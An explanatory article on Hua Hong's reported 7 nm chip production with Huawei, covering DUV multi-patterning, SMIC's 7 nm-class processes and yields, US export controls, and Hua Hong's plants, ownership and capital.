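# Hua Hong's 7-nanometre AI chip production with Huawei

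## What a 7 nm foundry is and why China has so few

On 16 March 2026, Reuters reported that Hua Hong Group, China's second-largest chipmaker, was preparing a 7-nanometre (7 nm) manufacturing process at a plant in Shanghai. Reuters cited four unnamed people, three of whom said Huawei was collaborating on the technology. At the time, SMIC was the only other Chinese company that could make 7 nm chips. Chips of this class can be used as artificial intelligence (AI) processors, and since 2022 US export rules have made the best foreign ones hard for Chinese companies to buy.

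Hua Hong Group is a state-owned company in Shanghai and the parent of all the Hua Hong chip plants. Its subsidiary Huali Microelectronics (Huali) makes the group's logic chips, which process data rather than store it, and Reuters attributed the 7 nm work to Huali. In September 2026, the group's listed company, Hua Hong Semiconductor, completed the share issue for its purchase of 97.5% of Huali, according to Chen (2026), in *Hua Hong Grace completes Huali Micoelectronics acquisition, state parent raises stake*. SMIC, also based in Shanghai, is China's largest contract chipmaker and the third largest in the world. Huawei, best known for telecoms equipment and phones, designs the Ascend AI processors. ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon.

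Huali and SMIC are foundries, which manufacture chips that other companies have designed. TSMC (2025), the Taiwanese company that is now by far the largest foundry, dates the business of making only other companies' chips to its own founding in 1987. A company such as Huawei can design an AI processor with engineers and software, but it cannot sell the processor until a foundry with a good enough manufacturing process agrees to make it.

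### From a design to a packaged chip

In a tape-out, the chip designer sends its finished design to the foundry for a first physical prototype. Engineers then test the prototype and often correct the design before anyone orders chips in quantity. A tape-out at a new plant therefore means that a customer is trying the process, but volume production can still be a long way off.

The foundry starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across. Li (2023) describes the next steps in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, an explainer published by ASML. One machine deposits a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material, and another coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive layer. A lithography machine then shines ultraviolet light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, and its optics shrink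 that pattern onto the resist. With the most common type of resist, the exposed areas become soluble and wash away. Gases or chemical baths etch the pattern into the material underneath. A beam of ions may also alter how well parts of the silicon conduct, which is how the foundry makes transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. The foundry then strips the remaining resist and starts the next layer.

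Each exposure covers only a small part of the wafer. As ASML's *lithography principles* explains, the machine prints the pattern once, moves the wafer slightly and prints another copy, until the wafer is full of identical, unfinished chips. A chip has dozens of layers. According to Li, the whole process takes thousands of steps and more than three months.

With so many steps, small failure rates compound quickly. If a process had 1,000 steps and each spoiled 0.1% of the chips, only about 37% would survive (0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times). If each step spoiled 0.01% instead, about 90% would survive. Real defects are less evenly spread, but this helps explain why a new process tends to start with poor results, and why extra steps add the cost of more spoiled chips to the cost of machine time.

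At the end, a diamond saw cuts the wafer into separate chips, called dies. A wafer can hold thousands of small dies but only a few dozen large ones, such as large AI processors. The yield is the share of dies that work. A wafer with 60 large dies, of which 20 work, has a yield of one third and costs as much to process as one on which all 60 work. Chipmakers state a plant's capacity in wafers per month. The number of usable chips is the number of wafers multiplied by the dies on each wafer and by the yield, which companies seldom publish.

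A working die is only one part of an AI processor. A packaging plant mounts the die on a base that connects it to the rest of the system and, for AI, places stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to it so that the processor can fetch data very fast. These packages are growing, and TSMC (2026) plans one for 2028 that holds about ten large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks. A foundry's customer may therefore have to wait for memory even after the foundry has delivered all the dies it ordered.

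### What the "7 nm" in the name refers to

The "7 nm" in a 7 nm chip names a manufacturing generation, or "node", and no part of the chip has to measure 7 nanometres. The name of a node used to be a measurement, and the technology journalist Moore traces how that changed in *The Node Is Nonsense*. Until the mid-1990s, a chip's gate length (the gap that current crosses inside a transistor) was roughly equal to half the distance between neighbouring wires, so either could stand for the generation. Engineers shrank both by about 30% with each generation, which roughly halved the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) and so doubled the number that fit.

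Then chipmakers began to shrink the gate faster than everything else, so the 130 nm generation had 70 nm gates. By 2011, features could also be larger than the generation's name suggested. Intel's 22 nm transistors had 26 nm gates, and half the distance from one wire to the next was 40 nm. For the 7 nm generation, the industry's technical roadmap lists a gate length of 20 nm and a distance of 54 nm from one gate to the next.

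The "7 nm" label indicates a density of about 100 million transistors per square millimetre, by Moore's figure. Even as a guide to density it is imprecise, because each company chooses its own process names. In 2021 Intel renamed a version of its 10 nm process "Intel 7", which was reasonable because it was about as dense as TSMC's 7 nm process. "7 nm class" is a safer term for the fairly wide range of processes with comparable density and performance. SMIC makes the Kirin 9030 processor for Huawei's phones on its N+3 process, which is denser than its earlier ones, but Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, still places it in the 7 nm class. The label alone doesn't establish how fast a company's chips run, how much power they draw or what they cost.

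### Why AI processors need advanced processes

An AI processor performs a huge number of simple multiplications and additions at once. Its speed depends largely on how many arithmetic circuits fit on the chip and how much electricity each calculation uses, because a chip that draws too much power overheats. Smaller transistors help with both. According to the European business association ERT, the industry's long-term growth is based on shrinking transistors to cut the energy, cost and time of a computation.

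The gain varies from one generation to the next. TSMC advertises up to 30% more speed, 55% less power and three times the logic density for its 7 nm process compared with its 16 nm process. Its researchers reported a smaller gain from 7 nm to 5 nm, with about 1.84 times the density and either 15% more speed or 30% less power. These are a seller's figures, and real designs rarely get the full benefit, but they give a fair idea of the scale.

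By TSMC's figures, a circuit made at 7 nm takes up 1.84 times the area of the same circuit at 5 nm and draws about 1.4 times the power at equal speed. A company that stays at 7 nm can compensate by building larger dies or putting more dies in a data centre, and by paying for the extra electricity. But this uses more wafers for the same amount of computing, and China is short of advanced wafers.

The leading AI chips have used processes newer than 7 nm for some time. Nvidia's Blackwell processors and AMD's MI300 series use 4 nm variants, which TSMC counts in its 5 nm generation, according to heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*, a report on the company's results for the third quarter of 2025. The table compares 7 nm with the newer processes that TSMC sells. The starting dates come from TSMC and the revenue shares from the Taiwanese reporter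 黃 (2026), in *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*.

| TSMC process | Start of volume production | Share of wafer revenue, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | 2018 | 10% |
| 5 nm | 2020 | 28% |
| 3 nm | 2022 | 33% |
| 2 nm | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 8% |

7 nm is three generations old, and TSMC has more generations scheduled up to 2029, but it is still a large business. TSMC's total revenue in that quarter was $46.7 billion, most of it from wafers, so 7 nm brought in roughly $4 billion. Hua Hong's revenue from all its processes in all of 2025 was $4.5 billion, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

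### Two kinds of light

Lithography decides how fine a pattern a plant can print. The rule of thumb, which engineers call the Rayleigh criterion, is

smallest half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

where the half-pitch is half the distance between neighbouring lines, the numerical aperture measures how tightly the optics focus the light, and k₁ stands for everything else about the process. For a single exposure k₁ cannot go below 0.25.

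Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines send light with a wavelength of 193 nm through a film of water, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. This gives them a theoretical half-pitch limit of about 36 nm in a single exposure. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light and mirrors in place of lenses, and with the usual aperture of 0.33 their limit is about 10 nm. The finest wiring in the 7 nm generation has a half-pitch of about 18 nm on the industry's roadmap, so an EUV machine can print it in one exposure. A plant that has only DUV machines must build each fine pattern from several coarser ones, a technique called multi-patterning.

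TSMC's first 7 nm process did not use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. The company introduced EUV in a later version, N7+, and relied on it heavily at 5 nm. So 7 nm is the last generation for which a Chinese foundry can follow TSMC's route using only deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines.

Only ASML makes EUV machines, and export restrictions forbid it to sell them to China. The situation is less clear for DUV machines. In March 2026, heise online judged Chinese lithography machines adequate only down to 28 nm and inferred that Hua Hong might be using older ASML equipment. By July, there were reports, relayed in DIGITIMES's *Shanghai rises as China's lithography hub* (2026), that a Chinese immersion DUV machine was in mass production, though that does not establish that a 7 nm line can depend on it.

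### The American restrictions, 2019 to 2024

The United States first restricted a single company, Huawei, which it put on the Entity List in 2019. Exporters need a licence to ship controlled goods to companies on that list. *Semiconductors*, an overview from the German China research institute MERICS, counts 33 of Huawei's 92 core suppliers as American. In 2020 Washington extended the restriction to goods that foreign companies make with American technology, and Huawei lost its foundry, TSMC, which had been making its 7 nm phone processors since 2018. Over the same period the Dutch government, under American pressure, withheld the licence that ASML needed to ship EUV machines to China. In October 2022 the US extended its controls to the whole country, requiring licences for powerful AI chips and for equipment going to any Chinese plant that makes logic chips of the 16 or 14 nm class or better,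 which includes any 7 nm line. Washington revised and widened the rules in 2023, and in December 2024 it added HBM and more types of chipmaking equipment. ASML is also barred from selling its best DUV machines to China. A machine that builds up a pattern in several exposures must align each one with the last, and heise online gives 1.5 nm as the best alignment accuracy that ASML may sell to China, while its newest models manage less than 1 nm.

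### How scarce 7 nm capacity is

Few companies anywhere make chips this advanced. The American foundry GlobalFoundries dropped its 7 nm project in 2018, citing the cost, and by 2020, according to Moore, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were still pursuing the most advanced logic processes. Those three could buy any machine they could afford, while SMIC had to work without EUV. MERICS estimates that SMIC reached 7 nm roughly five years after TSMC.

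Estimates of what China can now make are rough. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) summarises a February 2026 report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, which put the country's output of relatively advanced chips at fewer than 20,000 wafers, presumably per month. Nikkei's sources described a goal of 100,000 within one to two years, and some mentioned another 500,000 by 2030. TSMC makes about 1.3 million wafers a month, according to heise online, though that includes all its older processes. Two of Reuters' sources said Huali planned to start with a few thousand.

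## How SMIC made 7 nm chips without EUV machines, 2020 to 2026

Huali has to reach 7 nm with DUV immersion machines, because no Chinese foundry can buy EUV ones. SMIC has already done this. Outside engineers have bought its chips, cut them open and measured them, so its method is fairly well known. Its costs and the share of its chips that are defective are much less certain.

### How fine a single exposure can print

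By the Rayleigh criterion, the finest half-pitch that a machine can print in one exposure is k₁ times the wavelength, divided by the numerical aperture. The factor k₁ depends on many details of the process, including the photoresist, the mask and the angle of the light, and a plant that wants reliable results has to stay a little above the physical limit of 0.25 that ASML gives. For a DUV immersion machine with k₁ at 0.28:

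0.28 × 193 nm ÷ 1.35 ≈ 40 nm

These lines repeat every 80 nm, a distance that engineers call the pitch.

Real machines come close to this figure. Laser Focus World's *Production optical lithography equipment accomplishes the seemingly impossible* (2008) describes an ASML machine with the same wavelength and aperture that could print at 38 nm, which is a pitch of 76 nm. Ten years later, TSMC chose 76 nm as the tightest single-exposure pitch in N7, its first 7 nm process, according to the chip reference site WikiChip. Even a k₁ of 0.25 would only reduce the pitch to about 71.5 nm, and the finest features of a 7 nm chip have pitches of 30 to 40 nm.

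### Doubling and quadrupling the lines

The simplest kind of multi-patterning splits a dense pattern between two masks. The plant prints and etches every second line, coats the wafer with fresh photoresist and prints the missing lines in the gaps. Any misalignment between the two exposures changes the spacing between the lines. If the second set lands 3 nm too far to the left, the gap to the left of each of its lines is 3 nm too narrow and the gap to the right is 3 nm too wide.

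For the finest layers, foundries therefore use self-aligned double patterning, in which a single exposure fixes the position of all the lines. Pflüger, Kline and colleagues (2019), in *Extracting Dimensional Parameters of Gratings Produced with Self-Aligned Multiple Patterning Using GISAXS*, describe the steps. With an 80 nm starting pitch, and with widths chosen here to keep the sums simple, they are:

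1. The plant prints lines with an 80 nm pitch and trims them to a width of 20 nm, which leaves gaps of 60 nm.
2. It coats the whole surface with an even film 20 nm thick, covering the tops and sides of the lines and the floor of the gaps.
3. It etches straight down. This clears the film from the tops and floors but leaves an upright wall, called a spacer, on each side of every line.
4. It removes the original lines with a chemical that does not attack the spacers. Two spacers remain for every original line, so the pitch is now 40 nm.

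Self-aligned quadruple patterning repeats steps 2 to 4 with films of a suitable thickness, using the spacers as the new starting lines. This reduces the pitch from 40 nm to 20 nm.

No 7 nm process needs a pitch as small as 20 nm. The tightest features are usually the fins, the thin upright ridges of silicon that carry current through each transistor. WikiChip lists a fin pitch of 30 nm for TSMC's N7, which requires quadrupling from lines printed 120 nm apart. TSMC kept the pitch of the closest wires at 40 nm so that doubling would be enough. This matters because a chip has only one layer of fins, while N7 has five layers of wiring at that pitch. GlobalFoundries also planned to use quadrupling for the transistors and doubling for the wires in the 7 nm process that it later dropped.

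### What the extra steps cost

Spacers can only form long parallel lines, but a circuit needs shorter pieces, so the plant has to expose the wafer again with a cut mask, which marks the sections to remove. It may need more than one cut mask if the cuts are very close together. A quadrupled layer takes at least two exposures, plus two extra rounds of deposition and etching. Fomenkov, Hsu and van Es write in *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moore's Law* that EUV light eliminates a number of these steps. They worked for ASML, which sells the EUV machines, but TSMC's decision to move four critical layers to EUV in N7+ supports their claim. N7+ entered mass production in 2019, a year after N7.

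Each additional exposure also uses time on a lithography machine that could have gone to another wafer. Foundries that can buy more machines can make up for the lost time. A Chinese foundry cannot count on buying more, so multi-patterning reduces the number of wafers it can make.

Aligning the layers is also difficult. *Calibration-based overlay sensing with minimal-footprint targets* (2021) puts the tolerance for misalignment between layers at a few nanometres in advanced processes, and the industry's roadmap lists 3.6 nm for the 7 nm generation. If a feature's position depends on four successive alignments, each with an independent error of 1.5 nm, the typical total error is 3 nm (1.5 × √4), which uses up most of the allowance. An error of 1.5 nm is the best accuracy that ASML is allowed to sell to China. Wafers also deform unevenly, so engineers who measure the error at a few points cannot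 be sure what it is elsewhere.

Spacers reduce this problem but don't remove it. *Self-Aligned Double Patterning Friendly Configuration for Standard Cell Library Considering Placement* (2014) explains that a spacer fixes the edge of any line that lies against it, but a shift in the second mask changes the width of any line that has an edge defined by that mask. Chip designers therefore have to arrange their circuits so that as few edges as possible depend on the second mask.

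Small errors in the first exposure also carry through to the finished pattern. Pflüger and colleagues studied test lines with a printed pitch of 128 nm and a final pitch of 32 nm. For the finished lines and gaps all to be 16 nm wide, the printed lines have to be 48 nm wide. If they come out at 50 nm, the finished gaps measure 18, 16, 14 and 16 nm in a repeating sequence. Engineers call this unevenness pitch walking. When the plant uses such lines as a template for etching fins, slightly uneven gaps can lead to large differences in etch depth. Pitch walking is also hard to detect. Using an X-ray method, Pflüger and colleagues could measure it only to within 0.5 to 2 nm.

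All this lowers the yield and lengthens the time that a wafer spends in the plant.

### SMIC's first 7 nm-class chips, 2020 to 2022

SMIC revealed its first 7 nm-class process, N+1, early in 2020, and later that year the chip designer Innosilicon announced a tape-out on it, according to the technology site Appuals. SMIC said N+1 used 57% less power than its 14 nm process and cut the area of logic circuits by 63%, but improved performance by only 20%. It also said N+1 matched other companies' 7 nm processes in power and stability but not in performance. SMIC aimed the process at low-cost products.

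The first physical evidence came from a Bitcoin mining machine. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to see how they were made, reported in *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* that SMIC appeared to have used 7 nm technology for the machine's processor, which had been shipping since July 2021. The finding caused an uproar when it became public in July 2022, although Clarke pointed out in *Misplaced outrage over near-7nm SMIC chip* that people in the industry had long known of tape-outs.

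A mining chip is about the easiest product to start with. SemiAnalysis' *China's SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs* (2022) gives the area of SMIC's chip as 19.3 mm², and dies that small are much less likely to contain a defect than large ones. A mining chip also repeats one simple circuit many times and needs little memory. TechInsights described the find as a possible step towards a true 7 nm process, which would include dense memory cells.

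It was debatable whether N+1 counted as a 7 nm process. Design & Reuse's *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean* (2022) noted that its gates and wires had the same pitches as those of TSMC's 10 nm process, and that its fins were even further apart. But its standard cells, the small blocks from which designers assemble a circuit, were only six wiring tracks tall, the same as in TSMC's 7 nm process and down from 8.25 in TSMC's 10 nm process. SMIC had therefore gained much of its density by redesigning the cells, without printing finer lines. TechInsights later compared the chip directly with TSMC's 7 nm process, found similarities and confirmed the 7 nm label.

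### Huawei's phone processors, 2023 to 2025

In September 2023, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a Kirin 9000S processor that SMIC had made on N+2, its second 7 nm-class process. The die measures 107 mm², according to TechInsights' *Technology Discovery*, more than five times the area of the mining chip and almost the same as the Kirin 9000, which TSMC had made for Huawei on its 5 nm process. The Kirin 9000S also contains the dense memory that the mining chip lacked. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis* describes N+2 as the first process the company had found from a Chinese foundry that could support a complete phone processor without EUV.

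The claim that SMIC used no EUV machines is partly an inference. A teardown shows the shape and material of the structures on a chip, but TechInsights' *SMIC's Next Generation Process* acknowledges that a teardown cannot identify the machines that made them. The main reason to believe that SMIC used only DUV is that ASML has never been allowed to ship an EUV machine to China. This is consistent with the measured pitches, all of which DUV multi-patterning can produce.

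SMIC then stayed on N+2 for about two years. Huawei used the process again for the Kirin 9010 and then for the Kirin 9020. Sohail reported in *Huawei's Pura 70 Ultra Teardown Reveals The Kirin 9010 Is Mass Produced* that the 9010 was made on N+2.

### N+3 and the 2026 teardown

SMIC's next process appeared in the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 series. In *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, published on 11 December 2025, TechInsights identified the process as N+3 and judged it still well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes.

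Ahmad and Wagner's *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, published in June 2026, gave detailed measurements of the Kirin 9030. They sliced through the chip and photographed the cross-sections with an electron microscope. They did the same with the Helio G99, a cheap phone processor from the Taiwanese company MediaTek. TSMC makes that chip on N6, a later version of its 7 nm process that uses EUV on some layers. The table compares their SMIC results with WikiChip's figures for N7. The N+2 column is calculated from the percentage changes they report.

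| | TSMC N7 | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 57 nm | 63 nm | 57 nm |
| Pitch of the finest wires, inside cells | 40 nm | 40 nm | 32.5 nm |
| Pitch of the wires between cells | 40 nm | 42 nm | 40 nm |
| Height of the densest standard cell | 240 nm | 252 nm | 228 nm |

The most important change is in the second row. Doubling a 76 nm pitch gives 38 nm, and even at the physical limit of DUV immersion it gives just under 36 nm. SMIC could still make these wires by doubling on N+2, but at 32.5 nm it has to quadruple them, as it does the fins, which Ahmad and Wagner trace back to a printed pitch of 128 nm. The wires' widths alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm, which supports this reading because quadrupling leaves this kind of repeating unevenness. Another wiring layer has a pitch of 38 nm, about the smallest that doubling can produce.

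These dimensions are only a few nanometres and come from a few cuts, so small differences mean little. For example, WikiChip gives a fin pitch of 30 nm for N7, while Ahmad and Wagner measured 34 nm on N6 and expected 33 nm.

The gate pitch and cell height together make an N+3 cell about 18% smaller than an N+2 cell. In December 2025, Tom's Hardware had mistakenly read TechInsights' summary to mean that the transistor dimensions had hardly changed.

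Ahmad and Wagner calculate a density of 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre for N+3 and 107.7 million for N6. The two processes have the same gate pitch, and the 5% difference is almost exactly what N+3's shorter cell would produce. SMIC shortened the cell partly by placing the electrical contact for each gate directly above the working part of the transistor, whereas N6 places it to the side. This saves space but makes the process harder to control.

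The Kirin 9030 matches N6 in density but remains well behind current phone processors. Its fastest core draws 4.5 W, while one of Apple's low-power cores draws 1 W and does 20% more integer work, making it more than five times as efficient. Part of that gap comes from chip design and part from the newer TSMC processes Apple uses, so it is a poor measure of SMIC's manufacturing alone. A comparison with the Kirin 9020 is a little more informative. The 9030's smallest cores are 45% more efficient at integer work, but its middle cores are 7% less efficient, and neither kind could hold its rated top speed in tests.

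SMIC can probably go further with DUV. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that an N+4 process could reach 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, about the density of TSMC's 5 nm process. But the wires between cells would need a pitch of about 35 nm and would have to be patterned by quadrupling instead of doubling. At least one other wiring layer might need the same change. The research group Epoch AI expects Huawei to use N+4 for an AI processor in late 2028. Nvidia's Rubin processors already use a TSMC process with 224 million transistors per square millimetre.

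### Estimates of SMIC's yield

SMIC does not publish its yields, and a teardown cannot reveal them because only working chips are sold. The published estimates come from consultants, banks and unnamed engineers, mostly through the press. In February 2024 Asia Times relayed a Financial Times report alongside the opinions of chip engineers. LaPedus, in *Can China Make 5nm Chips?*, quotes the consultant Sam Wang, who modelled three Huawei chips of different sizes. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* reports the bank's forecast. Two Tom's Hardware articles give estimates for particular AI chips. *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* cites Bloomberg on the Chinese chip designer Cambricon, and *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* discusses a Korean report on Huawei's Ascend 910B.

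| Origin of the estimate | Chip or process | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Experts cited by the Financial Times, February 2024, in Asia Times | SMIC 7 nm | Less than a third of TSMC's |
| Chip engineers, February 2024, in Asia Times | SMIC 7 nm | 50% |
| Wang, in LaPedus | 7 nm class, from a phone processor to a large AI chip | 46% down to 25% |
| Morgan Stanley, forecast for the end of 2025, in Wccftech | AI chips from SMIC | 30% |
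| Bloomberg, in Tom's Hardware | Cambricon's largest dies, on N+2 | About 20% |
| Korean report, in Tom's Hardware | Ascend 910B | 20%, on one reading |

The yield estimates range from 20% to 50%. Die size accounts for much of this spread, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Wang's estimates fall by almost half from the smallest chip to the largest. Yields of roughly 45 to 50% for phone processors and 20 to 30% for large AI dies would fit nearly everything in the table.

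The people quoted may also be defining yield differently. A die with a few broken cores can often be sold as a slower product. Tom's Hardware found that the Korean sentence about the Ascend 910B could mean either that four in five chips were useless or only that four in five had some defect. It thought a true yield of 20% would be too low to make production worthwhile. In Bloomberg's figure for Cambricon, dies that miss their speed or voltage targets count as failures, though some might still be saleable.

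Other claims have been more extreme in both directions. SemiAnalysis rejected a circulating yield figure of 10% for N+2 and judged the yields to be good. Wccftech reported a rumour of 60 to 70% for SMIC's "5 nm" process but advised readers not to trust it. Wang's range for a 5 nm-class process is 15 to 36%. In a Korean article copied on the SemiWiki forum, Kiwoom Securities analyst Park Yoo-ak expected around 30%, compared with more than 90% for TSMC. These estimates probably refer to the process that came to market as N+3.

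In March 2026, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* argued that N+3 was good enough for phones but would not be viable for data-centre processors, because yields on such large dies would be too low. By then, according to Epoch AI, Huawei was already mass-producing an AI processor on N+3, the Ascend 950PR. It has two dies of about 400 mm² each, while its predecessor, the 910C, had two of about 665 mm². Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably made the dies smaller to improve yield. TechInsights moved closer to this view in May, when *The $100 Billion Question* said that smaller dies in advanced packages could give Chinese companies reasonable yields and large volumes.

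Huawei's past sales are a poor guide to SMIC's yields, however, because TSMC reportedly made many of the dies in the 910C.

The Financial Times also reported that SMIC charged 40 to 50% more than TSMC for comparable processes. If that premium applies to each wafer and SMIC's yield is a third of TSMC's, a customer pays more than four times as much for each working die as it would at TSMC. Huawei cannot go back to TSMC, so it may accept such a price, but it would have good reason to want a second supplier.

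### What Huali could take over from SMIC

SMIC has shown that a Chinese foundry can make 7 nm-class chips in commercial quantities with DUV machines. The Financial Times report described SMIC as relying on American and Dutch equipment that it already had. Huali could do the same if it has enough suitable machines.

Huali may also have SMIC's process technology. Ahmad and Wagner state that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong, on the government's orders and against its own preference. They do not say how they know this. Reuters' sources instead described a collaboration with Huawei, though both accounts could be true. A licence would help Huawei as well as Huali. When TSMC moved from N7 to N7+, customers had to redo the physical layout of their chips because the two processes were incompatible. If Huali follows SMIC's design rules closely, Huawei could have existing chips made there with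 far less work.

Even with SMIC's recipe, Huali would have to tune each step on its own machines, find its own sources of defects and train its own staff to match SMIC's yields. SMIC took a little over two years to go from shipping a small mining chip to supplying a phone processor, and it already had a 14 nm process when it began. Huali's plant in Shanghai is listed as making 28 and 22 nm chips, so it has further to go, even if it can avoid some of SMIC's mistakes. SMIC also had an easier start because it shipped its first 7 nm-class chips 15 months before the American controls of October 2022. Huali has to equip and maintain its line under those controls.

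## Hua Hong's plants, owners and money, 1996 to 2026

Hua Hong Semiconductor, the group's listed company, has no plant that makes logic chips finer than 40 nm. The group's more advanced chips come from a business it has kept outside the listed company. Reuters linked the 7 nm work to Hua Hong Semiconductor's purchase of Huali Microelectronics, but company filings make it almost certain that the purchase did not include Fab 6, the reported site of that work.

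### A maker of older chips

Hua Hong Group began as a state project. Hua Hong Semiconductor's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026) gives April 1996 as the group's incorporation date, and the first plant followed a year later. The listed company dates from 2005 and has its registered office in Hong Kong. Its three oldest plants belong to a Shanghai subsidiary formed by the merger of two local chipmakers, Hua Hong NEC and Grace.

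Most of Hua Hong's plants make speciality chips. A speciality foundry keeps an older process, with larger transistors, and adds components to it, such as flash memory cells, light sensors or transistors that can switch several hundred volts. Its chips go into identity cards, phone chargers, cameras and electric cars, where smaller transistors would bring little benefit.

The table lists the group's main plants. The details of Fabs 1, 2, 3, 7 and 9 come from Hua Hong Semiconductor's reply to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange (华虹半导体, 2026). The date for Fab 5 is the year Huali Microelectronics was founded, and the date for Fab 6 is an estimate based on a large capital increase.

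| Plant | City | Wafer size | Project began | Processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fab 1 | Shanghai | 200 mm | 1997 | 95 nm and older |
| Fab 3 | Shanghai | 200 mm | 2000 | 90 nm and older |
| Fab 2 | Shanghai | 200 mm | 2006 | 180 nm and older |
| Fab 5 | Shanghai | 300 mm | 2010 | 65/55 and 40 nm |
| Fab 6 | Shanghai | 300 mm | About 2016 | 28 and 22 nm |
| Fab 7 | Wuxi | 300 mm | 2018 | 90 to 55 nm |
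| Fab 9 | Wuxi | 300 mm | 2023 | 65/55 to 40 nm |

The listed company's revenue rose from $2.0 billion in 2024 to $2.4 billion in 2025, when its plants ran above their rated capacity, but its shareholders' profit was only $55 million. The business as a whole made a net loss of 807 million yuan, but state-backed funds and companies own 49% of each of the two Wuxi plants and absorb their share of the losses. According to 华虹宏力's *2026 年半年度报告* (2026), the half-year report that the company published under its new name, revenue in the first six months of 2026 was 19% higher than a year earlier and shareholders' profit rose from 74 million to 399 million yuan.

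heise online put Hua Hong's 2025 revenue at $4.5 billion, which presumably covers the whole group. Hua Hong Semiconductor and Huali Microelectronics together account for about $3.1 billion of that. If both figures are right, the group's other businesses brought in roughly $1.4 billion, and Fab 6 probably earned much of it.

Peng Bai, who runs the listed company, knows advanced manufacturing well. He earned a doctorate in physics from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in 1991. At Intel he worked on process integration, which means making thousands of manufacturing steps work together, then directed yield engineering and research, and rose to corporate vice president. From 2022 he was chief executive of the chip company Rong Semiconductor. He became president of Hua Hong Semiconductor on 1 January 2025 and chairman on 31 October. His experience suits a 7 nm project, but his official biography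 lists posts only at the listed company and its subsidiaries, so his appointment is weak evidence that he is involved in one.

### Huali, Fab 5 and Fab 6

Huali Microelectronics was founded in January 2010 to make 65 and 55 nm chips, which then counted as advanced logic. According to the deal's financial adviser, 国泰海通证券 (2026) (Guotai Haitong Securities), Shanghai Alliance Investment subscribed 68% of the initial 6.6 billion yuan, and Hua Hong Group, Hua Hong NEC and Grace shared the rest equally. Shanghai Alliance Investment is also a large shareholder in Hua Hong Semiconductor.

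Huali began with a 65 nm process that it licensed in 2010 from imec, a Belgian research centre, and used to develop its own 55 and 40 nm versions. It introduced its first phone camera sensor at 55 nm in 2013 and began volume production of such sensors in 2014. Later it licensed a type of flash memory from the American company Cypress. If SMIC is licensing its 7 nm-class processes to Hua Hong, as Ahmad and Wagner state, Huali would be relying on licensed technology again. Huali took about four years to go from the imec licence to volume production of those sensors, which gives a rough idea of how long that step can take.

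Fab 5 can process 38,000 wafers a month, and in 2025 it ran at 103% of that capacity. Much of its equipment is old. When the exchange asked why Huali Microelectronics' fixed assets had such a low book value, Hua Hong said that it had bought many key machines early and had not invested heavily since.

In December 2016, Shanghai Alliance Investment and the newly founded Shanghai Integrated Circuit Fund subscribed another 14 billion yuan, which raised Huali Microelectronics' registered capital from 7.9 billion to 21.9 billion. If little of this went into Fab 5, the most likely use was a second plant, Fab 6. Three years later, Hua Hong Group bought Shanghai Alliance Investment's half of the company for about 11.5 billion yuan and became the majority owner.

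Hua Hong has also claimed a 14 nm process, which would be an important step between Fab 6's listed processes and 7 nm. Foundries generally use flat transistors at 28 and 22 nm and switch to fins at 16 or 14 nm. There is little evidence that Hua Hong ever made 14 nm chips in volume. Fab 6's listed processes stop at 22 nm, and in its 2026 filings the group describes its advanced business only as working "below 40 nm", which could mean 28 nm or 7 nm. Hua Hong may have developed a 14 nm process, but no known product shows that it sold chips made on one.

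Hua Hong told the exchange that a foundry fixes a plant's process generation when it first invests in the plant, and that even moving below 40 nm requires simultaneous advances in deposition, etching and lithography. It was arguing that its plants do not compete with one another, so it had a reason to stress the differences between them. But if its account is right, a 7 nm line at Fab 6 would need a lot of new equipment.

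### The split of August 2025

Hua Hong separated Fab 5 from its more advanced business shortly before it announced the takeover. On 26 June 2025, Huali Microelectronics' shareholders voted to split off its long-term shareholdings in other companies, with the related business, staff, assets and debts, into a new company. Each shareholder would own the same percentage of the new company as of Huali Microelectronics. Huali Microelectronics received its new business licence on 21 August, and Hua Hong Semiconductor announced its plan to buy the company ten days later.

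Nearly all the capital appears to have gone to the new company. 国泰海通证券 gives only percentages for the capital increases of November 2023 and April 2025, but it is possible to work out the totals. The Shanghai Integrated Circuit Fund had subscribed 8.8 billion yuan in 2016 and took no part in the later increases. Its share shrank as others put in money, to 30.98% in 2023 and 15.72% in 2025. The total registered capital was therefore:

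- November 2023: 8.8 ÷ 0.3098 ≈ 28.4 billion yuan
- April 2025: 8.8 ÷ 0.1572 ≈ 56.0 billion yuan

The increase in April 2025 thus came to about 27.6 billion yuan, or $3.8 billion. Hua Hong Group subscribed roughly 20 billion of it. The rest came from the second phase of the national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, and from Guotou Xiandao, a fund whose partners are mostly Shanghai state companies. The split left Huali Microelectronics with 2.04 billion yuan of registered capital, less than 4% of the total. The other 54 billion or so presumably went to the new company.

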